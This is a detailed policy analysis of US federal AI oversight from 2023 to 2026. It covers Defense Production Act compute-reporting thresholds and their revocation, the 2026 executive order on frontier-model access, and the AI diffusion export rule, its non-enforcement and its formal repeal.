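Critics objected to the use of the Defense Production Act from the start. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, described the Act as a "Cold War–era law" for ensuring the nation's defence and contrasted it with the concerns behind the order, which included algorithmic discrimination and job losses. But the order dealt with those two concerns elsewhere, and the reporting requirements in Section 4.2 covered weapons, hacking and the theft of model weights, all clearly related to defence.

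A narrower version of the objection is harder to answer. Congress wrote the act to make sure that the country can produce what it needs in an emergency, and testing whether a chatbot helps people make pathogens has little to do with production. In an attempt to connect the two, the order described its aim as "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". A judge might have accepted that, since the act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, and BIS was only asking for information. The argument would have been much weaker for a rule that required developers to pass a test before releasing a model. No court ruled on the matter before Trump revoked the order.

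Others objected to the numbers themselves. When BIS later asked for comments on its proposed rule, Omaar (2024) criticised computing thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank generally sceptical of AI regulation. But the statutory objection was more serious, because a better number or measure would not have resolved it.

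### What companies reported

The 90 days ran out on 28 January 2024. The next day, Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that the Biden administration would start requiring developers to share their safety test results with the government. When BIS published its proposed rule in September, it said it had carried out a pilot survey earlier that year.

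Neither the government nor the companies that filed have published the answers. The Defense Production Act lets the government keep such information confidential, and companies have their own reasons to keep the details of how they guard their model weights private. There is no public list of the companies that filed, or of the models and clusters they reported.

The duty covered planned training as well as finished models, so a company preparing a run above 10^26 operations in 2024 had something to report even if it had never trained a model that large. Few companies were in that position. A pilot survey collects answers only once, while the order called for information "on an ongoing basis". The government probably got a snapshot of a few companies' plans in 2024 but could not track how those plans changed from one quarter to the next.

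Without a public record, it is also hard to judge what the country lost in January 2025. Supporters of the thresholds can't point to a danger that the reports revealed, and opponents can't show that they were useless. But a survey of a few large companies was clearly not a heavy burden on an industry that was spending tens of billions of dollars a year on data centres.

### The rule BIS proposed in September 2024

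The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a permanent reporting scheme on 11 September 2024 in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (89 FR 73612). The proposal would have added AI to the bureau's existing regulations on industrial surveys. It rested mainly on the 2023 order and the Defense Production Act, according to the law firm Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*.

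The rule would have required a company to notify BIS each quarter if it was training a model using more than 10^26 operations or acquiring a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, or planned to do either within six months. BIS would then have sent the company questions. Companies that failed to comply would have risked civil and criminal penalties. According to Hinckley Allen's *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*, the bureau expected the rule to affect only a small number of "well-resourced technology companies".

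The proposal changed one number from the order, raising the threshold for a cluster's network links from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. This would have exempted clusters with link speeds between those figures. The change probably made little difference, because the newest clusters already used links of 400 gigabits per second, and a cluster of the older A100 chips would have needed about 320,000 of them to reach the separate computing-speed threshold. But it shows how the Secretary's power to update the thresholds worked. It was the first change to a federal AI threshold, and the administration that had set the threshold loosened it.

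Hinckley Allen expected a final rule "in the coming months". Comments closed on 11 October 2024, which left BIS 101 days before the change of government. The Defense Production Act's own procedure for regulations requires at least 30 days for public comment, which is what BIS allowed, and written responses to the comments. An agency working quickly could do that in three months. The act also allows a temporary rule without prior comments when circumstances are urgent.

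BIS did not finish the reporting rule in time, probably because time was short and it had other priorities. It spent the same winter on chip exports, including the AI diffusion rule, which it could make binding without taking comments first. After the election on 5 November, finishing the reporting rule must also have looked like a poor use of staff, because Trump had campaigned on a promise to "repeal Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation", according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

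### Two orders in four days

Trump kept the promise on his first day in office. Executive Order 14148, titled "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions", revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. According to a note in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, the AI order appears in section 2(ggg), the 59th item on the list. In the opening of his order, Trump complains about inflation, illegal practices and diversity programmes across the government. The order gives no reason specific to AI or to the threshold of 10^26 operations, and a president does not need to give one to revoke an order.

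Trump gave his reasons three days later in Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". He described the earlier policies as barriers to innovation and made it national policy to sustain and enhance American dominance in AI. Again, his argument was about AI regulation in general. He did not discuss whether the reports had been costly, whether the thresholds were wrong or whether a lighter version would be enough. An agency that repealed a regulation with so little explanation would probably have lost in court, as the Transportation Department did when it tried to repeal a rule on airbags.

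The second order also told Trump's advisers to review everything that agencies had done under the revoked order. Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind anything that stood in the way of the new policy, or propose to do so. Until an agency could complete a repeal, it was to grant every exemption that the existing rules allowed.

### What lapsed and what survived

The revocation immediately ended the default thresholds, the Secretary's duty to keep them current, and the Secretary's duty to require reports. No regulation contained the thresholds, so BIS had nothing to repeal.

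The revocation ended the instruction to collect information from AI companies, but not the government's power to require it. That power comes from the Defense Production Act, and a 2012 executive order had already delegated it to the Commerce Department for industrial surveys. The day after the revocation, the Commerce Secretary could still have required AI companies to answer a survey about their planned training runs.

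The technical guidance that the government's standards institute had published under the order also remained available, though it had always been voluntary. Commerce also kept the AI Safety Institute, which it had set up to test advanced models. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and it continued to test models by agreement with their developers. The revocation did not affect the AI diffusion rule, which BIS had published a week before the inauguration, because the rule was a regulation under the export-control act.

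BIS never finalized the proposed reporting rule. Trump revoked the order it was meant to carry out, and on the same day he issued a memorandum freezing unfinished rules.

BIS's companion proposal on cloud customers, published in January 2024, would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs. BIS had finalized neither requirement when Biden left office, almost nine months after comments closed. The reporting requirement came from Biden's order and lost its legal basis when Trump revoked that order. The identity checks came from Executive Order 13984, which Trump had signed on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. He did not revoke that order in 2025, so BIS could still finalize the identity checks.

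### What a final rule would have changed

If BIS had issued the reporting rule in December 2024, the rule would have outlasted the order because its legal authority would have come from the Defense Production Act. BIS would have needed notice and comment to repeal it. Unlike the export-control act, the Defense Production Act does not exempt the agency's rules from ordinary judicial review. Companies would probably have owed at least one or two more quarterly reports.

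The new administration would have had several faster options, however. If the rule had not yet taken effect on 20 January, the administration could have tried to postpone it, at some legal risk. BIS could have declined to enforce the rule or stopped sending companies its follow-up questions. It might also have used the instruction in Executive Order 14179 to grant exemptions. A rule finished that late in 2024 would also have been recent enough for the new Congress, with both chambers controlled by the president's party, to disapprove it under the Congressional Review Act. Supporters of reporting would then have been worse off than they are now, because a disapproval also bars similar rules.

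The repeal also had no obvious plaintiff. When the Transportation Department scrapped its airbag rule, insurance companies sued because they paid for the injuries. AI developers would have welcomed the end of the reporting rule. Researchers and campaign groups would have struggled to show a loss, since they were never going to see the confidential reports.

Most of the Defense Production Act, the law behind the rule, also expires unless Congress periodically renews it. Congress missed the 2025 deadline, and most of the act's powers lapsed on 30 September, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four provisions that do not expire, and the power to demand information is not among them. Even if Trump had kept both the rule and the order, BIS would therefore have had little or no power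 to require a new report for about six weeks that autumn. Congress revived the powers in November, but only until 30 January 2026. In December it extended them to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's updated *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

A final rule would therefore have had modest benefits. It would have produced perhaps three quarters' worth of reports before the lapse, and it might have left a dormant rule for a later administration to revive. To make the duty last, Congress would have had to put it in a statute that did not need regular renewal.

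### Federal measures since the revocation

As of early December 2026, no federal rule requires AI developers to report or test a model because it exceeds a threshold. Several states have since written the 10^26 threshold into their own laws. The executive has created one new threshold for frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time, but it depends on companies' cooperation, and nobody outside the government and the industry knows what it is.

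For its first sixteen months, the administration mostly moved away from mandatory requirements for AI developers. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan favoured government testing of frontier models in partnership with developers, but did not require it. The law firm WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists two later steps: a December 2025 executive order that sought to counter state AI laws, and a March 2026 policy framework that advised Congress on a single federal approach.

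The change came after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its new model Mythos had exceptional abilities in cybersecurity and hacking. The White House prepared an order on early access to such models, then pulled it on 21 May after Trump reportedly worried that it would hold American companies back in competition with China. According to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), the draft would have asked developers to share a model with the government for up to 90 days before release, and the signed version reduced this to up to 30 days.

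Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Its opening section praises the administration for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" that Biden had placed on developers. Section 3 brings back a threshold of a very different kind, based on models' hacking abilities. The government is to test these abilities in a classified process, and the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or approval.

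| | 2023 order | 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| What the threshold measures | Training compute or cluster speed | Hacking ability in classified tests |
| Who could move it | Commerce Secretary | Director of the NSA |
| Could the public see it? | Yes | No |
| What it asked of companies | Mandatory reports | Voluntary early access |
| Statute behind it | Defense Production Act | None named |

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* points out that some of the new order's tasks resemble those in Biden's. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a benchmark able to detect a dangerous model is a better basis for review than the 2023 order was. A test of hacking ability does measure the danger more directly than a count of operations, but the new threshold is even easier to loosen. If a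 future NSA director decides that a model must be twice as capable before it counts, outsiders may never learn of the change. Wherever the threshold is set, companies have no duty that a court could enforce.

An article in Just Security points out that Trump's order names no law that would let the government compel anyone, whereas Biden's at least invoked the Defense Production Act. The article concludes that the administration could not lawfully have created a permit scheme this way, and that courts would quickly have stopped one.

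On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department turned to export controls, applying them to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and forcing the company to withdraw the models from public use. A report from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, apparently prompted the decision. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it followed no formal testing or agreed threshold. The restriction did not last, and by December the public could use a newer Fable model.

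Export law was poorly suited to the purpose, as an essay for the Harvard Law Review explains. Under one theory, giving foreigners access to a model exports any controlled technology it might produce for them. But those outputs do not exist yet, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not consider merely potential access a release. BIS could in principle have added the models themselves to its control list, but the category for model weights was part of the diffusion rule, which the same administration had abandoned in May 2025. Even so, a company in Anthropic's position had few ways to contest this use of export law, because the export-control act rules out ordinary lawsuits.

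The episode seems to have affected other developers. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, considers this licensing in effect, arguing that a request is hardly voluntary when the government has just forced a competitor's model offline. The sequence of events supports that reading for GPT-5.6, but two cases in one month are weak evidence of a standing system. The think tank concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It mainly objects that one president can make such decisions in secret, under unpublished standards.

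Officials completed the written framework in August, and it asks companies to share previews of powerful new models, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not released it on 10 September. It was still unpublished on 13 October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed which models it covers among the points still unclear.

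The administration then turned to pledges. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, says the terms tell companies to police themselves, with a vague reference to possible laws or regulations later.

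Mandatory reporting may return. On 15 October 2026, a White House task force on AI called the Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter. One of its leaders is to build a system through which AI companies would warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but the meeting did not cover any new laws or rules. The task force has until 12 February 2027 to decide how the government should handle the technology.

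## The AI diffusion rule, from publication to non-enforcement, January to May 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never finished its reporting rule for AI developers, but it did complete a much larger rule on exports, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule appeared in the *Federal Register* on 15 January 2025 (90 FR 4544), five days before the inauguration. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, capped the computing power most countries could buy, and controlled exports of model weights for the first time. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

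BIS had tried since October 2022 to keep even small numbers of advanced chips out of China. By 2025 it was also worried about large exports to other countries. Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries that BIS did not restrict, and a hostile government might steal a model trained on a large cluster in a country with poor security. BIS wanted AI to spread, or "diffuse", slowly enough for the US government to understand the risks of each generation of models before everyone had access to it.

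### Three groups of countries

The rule covered chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, as well as some less powerful chips with unusually high performance for their size. Access depended mainly on where the buyer was based.

| Group | Advanced chips | Weights of the most advanced closed models |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and 18 allies, such as Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | No licence needed once the buyer certified how it would use them | No licence needed |
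| Most other countries | Small orders freely, larger ones up to a cap, more for approved data centres | Normally refused, unless the recipient was a company from the top group with secure facilities |
| Countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran, plus Macau | Normally refused, as before | Normally refused |

The middle group had about 120 members, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. BIS reserved the top group for countries with measures against diversion and whose companies would use AI in ways that served shared security interests. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top group. Fortune's *Nvidia lashes out at Biden administration sweeping last minute export controls* (2025) named Mexico, Switzerland, Poland and Israel among the close partners left out.

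A university or start-up in a middle-group country could buy a modest number of chips each year without a licence. The seller needed a licence for a larger order, and BIS would normally grant it until the country reached its cap and refuse after that. A government that promised the US government it would protect the chips could have its cap raised by up to 100%. A company that wanted more chips could apply to become a "validated end user", with separate and much higher limits.

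Approved companies had to meet strict conditions, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces in full. Their server rooms could not have windows, and an accredited outside assessor had to certify their security every year. They also had to stop relying on advanced chips from Chinese companies. These conditions would have accounted for much of the rule's practical effect, because any company planning a very large data centre in the middle group would have had to accept them.

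### The limits in Nvidia chips

Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The country cap for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million TPP, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s.

| Limit | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer's small orders, per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| One country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
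| One country, with the maximum increase for assurances | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| One approved company in one country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

The country cap was low by the industry's standards. Over three years, it allowed a whole country half as many chips as xAI had announced for a single cluster in 2024. BIS measured the cap in computing power, not number of chips, so a country that bought newer, faster models would have received fewer chips. It could have bought only about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s, which are more than twice as fast as H100s.

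But a country could have more than 50,000 H100s, because chips for approved companies did not count towards its cap, and several such companies could operate there. Companies based in the top group could also get a single approval to build almost anywhere. They could place up to 25% of their total AI computing power in middle-group countries, with no more than 7% in any one country, and American companies had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. Poland could therefore have hosted a very large data centre if an approved company owned it.

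BIS chose the limits for approved companies so that their clusters would stay about 12 months behind the size needed for the most advanced models. It promised to review the limits each year with three other departments, and it set none beyond 2027. Like the thresholds in the 2023 executive order, these numbers were easy to change, and the new administration could have doubled them all in a short amendment.

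### The control on model weights

The new category, 4E091, covered the weights of closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with at least 10^26 operations. The 2023 order had used the same number for its reporting requirement. BIS argued that controlling less powerful models would be pointless because their weights were already in data centres around the world and foreign developers had similar models. Foreign customers could still use even the most advanced models over the internet, since that does not involve sending them the weights.

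BIS planned to refuse most applications to send these weights outside the top group because a single theft would be enough to lose control of them. Unlike someone who steals a chip, anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them indefinitely and remove the developer's safeguards.

The licensing threshold started at 10^26 operations but could rise. BIS exempted open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, and any closed model trained with less compute than it would take to match the best open one. The working threshold was therefore the larger of 10^26 operations and the compute needed to match the best open model. If somebody published a model that would take 4 × 10^26 operations to match, a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 would no longer need a licence.

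This adjustment could only loosen the control, and it did not need a decision by a new government. BIS asked the AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department to judge which open model was best and how much compute would match it, using "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks", but also let companies classify their own models. A lenient choice of benchmarks could have raised the threshold without any change to the regulation.

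*The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the exemptions made the weight control largely symbolic. BIS's answer was that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when a better open one was free to download. That is convincing while the best closed models are ahead of the best open ones, because the control then covers the models most worth stealing. If open models caught up, the control would cover almost nothing, but few closed models would be worth stealing.

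### The arguments for and against the rule

Industry began attacking the rule before BIS released it. In *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* (December 2024), Oracle's Ken Glueck compared the plan to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s scheme to give the US government access to encrypted phone calls, and predicted that the United States would cede most of the world's advanced AI projects to China. His *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (January 2025) called the draft "wildly overbroad". Trade associations for chip makers and their suppliers complained to Biden by letter, according to Virtualization Review's *Nvidia Blasts Biden AI Move, Lauds Trump Actions* (2025).

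Nvidia, which had more than 80% of the market for AI chips, was the most prominent critic. Its vice president Ned Finkle wrote that the rule would control technology already found in gaming PCs. This was mostly wrong, because although the fastest gaming chips exceeded 4,800 TPP, BIS extended a licence exception to chips not designed or marketed for data centres, and the exception applied in every country outside the embargoed group.

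Finkle had a better case when he complained that officials had drafted more than 200 pages in secret. Congress had exempted export rules from public comment in 2018, so BIS broke no law. But the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) ranked the rule among the Biden administration's most ambitious acts of economic policy, and BIS sought public comment only after it had become law. BIS also seems to have underestimated the work of complying. It expected 800 extra filings, at about half an hour for each licence application, and did not estimate the cost of bringing data centres up to the new security standard.

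The critics' most serious argument was that foreign buyers would turn to China. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that some of them cited drones, where the United States restricted its exports and Chinese models arguably filled the gap. China would have had difficulty doing the same with AI chips in the short run. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who ordered BIS staff not to enforce the rule, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and would sell most of them in China. Even if each chip had matched an H100, 200,000 would have equaled the combined caps of about four countries. The risk was greater over several years, because China could expand production and customers who had built their software around Huawei's chips might not switch back.

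Supporters thought doing nothing was also risky. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warned against moving a critical technology offshore and called for the world's AI to run "on American rails". Biden's Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, argued that the policy would build a trusted network of suppliers and users without stifling innovation (Fox Business, *Nvidia pushes back on Biden admin's 'misguided' AI order*). *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025), an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explained that the market would not solve the problem by itself, because companies build data centres where power is cheap and governments offer incentives, and some of those places are neither reliable American partners nor easy to shield from Beijing.

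Anthropic, which develops AI models, publicly backed the rule in April 2025 and wanted to lower the cap on chips that buyers in the middle group could get without a licence. Like Nvidia, it had a commercial interest in the rule, since tighter controls would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

The country groups were the hardest part of the rule to defend. Two European commissioners objected on the day BIS released it, arguing that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. Trump's Commerce Department later similarly complained that the rule had demoted dozens of countries to "second-tier status". The rule did allow governments in the middle group to earn a higher cap, and approved companies could exceed it. Still, it is hard to see why chips were so much safer in Spain than in Poland or Portugal, and a single European market does not work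 well with two sets of rules for chips.

These were good reasons to move some countries into the top group or raise their caps, but not for BIS to drop the security conditions or the control on model weights as well. The Transportation Department lost the airbag case over a similar gap in its reasoning, but the 2018 export-control act exempts BIS from that kind of review.

### The months before the deadline

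The rule took effect on 13 January, but BIS chose to give companies until 15 May to comply with most of it and until January 2026 to meet some of the security standards. It explained that companies needed time to study such a broad rule and comment on it. The delay also gave the new administration 115 days to act before anyone had to apply for a licence under the rule.

The rule had taken effect a week before the inauguration, so the postponements requested in Trump's freeze memorandum did not apply to it.

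Some lawyers expected the policy to survive. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), published ten days after the inauguration, advised clients to start preparing because the concerns behind the rule would "continue to motivate Trump Administration officials". A careful company would have followed this advice and spent money preparing for a rule the government soon abandoned. The public docket lists 67 comments, and two days before the comment period closed, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would not enforce the rule.

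### What the announcement did

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rescission in a press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). In it, the department argued that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with other countries. Kessler had told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS planned to publish a regulation "formalizing the rescission" and to issue a replacement later. BIS did not give a date for the replacement or describe what it would contain, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*.

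The press release exists in two versions. The department says it "initiated a rescission" in a PDF dated 12 May and "announced a rescission" on a web page dated 13 May. The law firm Akin's note *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) used "initiated" on 13 May and recorded an updated press release on 16 May, which suggests that BIS changed the wording after publication. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, treats the versions as two formats of one document.

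The department also softened a passage on Huawei. It had originally warned that using the company's Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls, but in the revised version it referred only to the "risks" of using them. This edit probably mattered more to the department than the change of verb.

"Initiated" suggests that a process has begun, while "announced" could give a hurried reader the impression that it is over. In either case, the regulations would not change until BIS published a new rule amending them. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's lawyers returned to the earlier wording, confirming to GAO that the department had only "initiated" a rescission, that this was not a final action, and that the diffusion rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations.

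The instruction to enforcement staff, by contrast, took effect immediately. The department told GAO that the instruction merely informed the public how it would use its discretion. GAO rejected that argument in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The policy covered every company and had no end date, and the department had not offered it as a draft or asked for comments. The press release described the rule's requirements in the past tense. The department had told GAO that the decision would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it was an internal matter.

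GAO compared the announcement with the Education Department's "on-ramp" for student loans, a year in which the government did not penalise borrowers for missing payments. GAO had decided that the on-ramp did not change borrowers' obligations, because they still owed the money and interest kept building up. Nothing comparable showed chip exporters that their duty continued. In GAO's view, the rights and obligations in the diffusion rule no longer applied in practice, although the rule remained law.

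GAO therefore concluded that the department should have sent the announcement to Congress before it could take effect. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that no legally valid action had excused exporters from complying. A company that shipped 60,000 H100s to Poland without a licence in the summer of 2025 would have broken a rule that its regulator had publicly promised not to enforce.

BIS could have avoided the problem by publishing a one-page amendment on 13 May, effective immediately, that moved the compliance date back a year. It used much the same method in November 2025 for its restrictions on the affiliates of blacklisted companies. A press release was slightly quicker and meant officials didn't have to settle the legal details before the deadline, but it left companies to work out which rules applied.

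### Whether anyone could have sued

The 2018 export-control act and *Heckler v. Chaney* made an ordinary lawsuit almost impossible. The few claims they left open would have been hard to win because Congress gave the executive so much discretion over exports.

A plaintiff would also have needed a concrete injury. Chip makers and cloud companies were pleased with the decision, and anyone who feared that China would obtain more chips would have struggled to show a personal loss. Courts rarely let one party demand that the government enforce the law against another. For this reason, the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Texas* (2023) that two states could not challenge the government's priorities for immigration arrests.

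The best candidate to sue might have been a company that wanted to use the rule, since it loosened controls for some buyers. Sellers had needed a licence since 2023 to send advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates or Vietnam, and the new exception for small orders would have let them ship up to 1,700 H100s a year to each buyer without one. GAO found that the announcement had suspended access to the new exceptions, among other things. A seller that lost such an order would have had a real injury, but it would have had to sue its own regulator over a fairly small sale.

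Any plaintiff would also have had to show that the announcement was final. Courts normally ask whether an agency has finished making its decision and whether the decision has legal consequences. The planned rescission clearly failed that test. The non-enforcement policy was more likely to pass because nothing about it was provisional, but GAO's opinion would not have settled the question. GAO explained that it was applying the Congressional Review Act, and that the courts' tests for when a private party may sue serve a different purpose. The act also bars judicial review of omissions under it, and most courts have read this to rule out lawsuits over an agency's failure to send a rule to Congress.

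The companies that opposed the diffusion rule could not easily have sued either. Nvidia would have faced the same exemption if it had challenged the rule in January, so it had to rely on persuading the next government. Opponents of the May decision were in the same position. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO in November 2025 whether the announcement was a rule, and GAO answered on 12 May 2026, exactly a year after the date on the PDF.

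## Eighteen months unenforced, then formal repeal, May 2025 to November 2026

The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, but the rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. The rule had added new controls and rewritten an older one that stopped Chinese companies from buying advanced chips through foreign subsidiaries. A formal repeal could have restored the older wording, but the announcement left the new wording in place, and exporters had to work out for themselves which parts of it the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still meant to enforce.

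BIS settled the question about Chinese subsidiaries on 31 May 2026. On 19 November it formally rescinded the diffusion rule in a document that also introduced new controls.

### How the new rule absorbed an older control

BIS's first restrictions on advanced chips, in 2022, depended mainly on where the chips were going, so a Chinese company could get round them by ordering through a subsidiary in another country. From 17 November 2023, BIS therefore also required a licence to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, wherever the company operated. The same applied if only the company's ultimate parent was headquartered there. The embargoed group, Country Group D:5 in the regulations, has more than 20 members, including China.

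BIS put this requirement in section 744.23 of its regulations, in a part that deals with particular buyers and uses. The diffusion rule then required a licence to send the most powerful chips anywhere in the world. That covered shipments to a Chinese-owned company in Malaysia, for example, so BIS moved those chips from section 744.23 to the worldwide requirement in section 742.6. It left the less powerful controlled chips in section 744.23.

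This tidying up would have been harmless if BIS had enforced the diffusion rule. But the 2023 requirement for the best chips now existed only in a provision that BIS had promised not to enforce. The requirement for weaker chips was still in section 744.23, and nobody had reason to doubt that it applied.

Suppose a Chinese internet company's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur wants to buy 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. In 2024 the seller needs a licence because the parent is headquartered in China, although a Malaysian-owned company could buy the same chips without one. By June 2025, section 744.23 no longer covers H100s. Section 742.6 does, and it requires a licence for buyers worldwide, but BIS has announced that it will not enforce the rule that created this requirement. The seller might take the announcement literally and ship the chips, or be cautious and apply for a licence or ask BIS.

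Engineers in Beijing could use the subsidiary's chips over the internet, so the subsidiary would not have to smuggle them into China. Export law allowed this too. BIS had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its regulations did not cover providing computing power remotely, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

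### The guidance of 31 May 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) eventually answered exporters' questions in a one-page document, *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which confirmed that sellers still needed a licence to supply a Chinese-owned company outside China. BIS reasoned that it had stopped enforcing only the "new compliance requirements" of the diffusion rule, whereas this licence requirement dated from 2023. Its non-enforcement policy covered section 742.6 only for buyers with no headquarters or ultimate parent in an embargoed country or Macau.

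BIS was therefore enforcing one provision against some buyers but not the rest. The regulations did not show this, because section 742.6 made no such distinction.

Under the guidance, genuine data-centre operators who otherwise followed the rules could, "until further notice", keep using and servicing chips that had already arrived. BIS also pointed companies to its procedure for reporting their own violations, which suggests it thought some of them might have broken the rules.

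Accounts differ on whether a gap existed. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026) described it as a "potential loophole" that the Commerce Department had created itself. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, gave the example of a Tencent subsidiary in Malaysia and called the situation "a HUGE problem". BIS's reasoning implies that there was no gap, since the requirement had applied all along.

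BIS has the better legal argument. The licence requirement was still in the regulations, and a press release could not remove it. It is also hard to believe that the department intended to let Chinese companies buy in Kuala Lumpur what they could not buy in Shanghai.

In practice, though, McGuire was probably right. The department had told its enforcement staff to ignore the diffusion rule, which was by then the only source of the requirement for top chips. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) had concluded 19 days before the guidance that the rule's obligations no longer applied in practice. If the exception for Chinese-owned buyers had been obvious, exporters would not have needed to ask about it.

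Sellers that shipped chips while the rule was unenforced face some legal risk. The government generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, so it could bring a case over a summer 2025 sale as late as summer 2030, well into the next presidency. The seller could argue that BIS had not given fair notice of what it was enforcing. A court might hear that argument, because the 2018 export-control act's bar on lawsuits has exceptions for penalty proceedings.

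### How many chips went through

There is no reliable count of the chips that Chinese-owned companies bought abroad during that year, and NTD reported that the number was unclear. The figure most often mentioned is one source's guess to the *South China Morning Post* that it was probably in the hundreds of thousands, according to Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* (2026).

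Even the unit is uncertain, because Tom's Hardware refers to chips at the top of its article and servers further down. A standard AI server contains eight chips, so hundreds of thousands of servers would mean well over a million chips, which seems too many for this group of buyers in a single year. Hundreds of thousands of chips is more believable. That would still match or exceed Kessler's estimate of Huawei's entire 2025 output, and Nvidia's best chips are faster than Huawei's.

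Tom's Hardware also suggests that the gap could explain a 366% rise in AI chip shipments to Malaysia in 2025. The rise is weak evidence, because American cloud companies were building large data centres there at the same time. Telling the two possible causes apart would require matching shipments to the owners of the companies that received them. BIS could probably get that information from sellers, but the guidance contained no figures.

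McGuire raised a second problem, that Chinese-owned companies might also have ordered chips of their own design from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips. BIS rules required TSMC to check such customers carefully, but the guidance did not clarify whether BIS was enforcing those rules. TSMC had reportedly sold out its most advanced production through 2028, which limited the practical danger.

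### What the repeal removed and what it kept

BIS published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, an interim final rule, on 19 November 2026 (91 FR 74970, document 2026-23529). The rule takes up 30 pages in the *Federal Register* and amends ten parts of the regulations. BIS listed the repeal of the diffusion rule last in the summary, after three sets of new restrictions.

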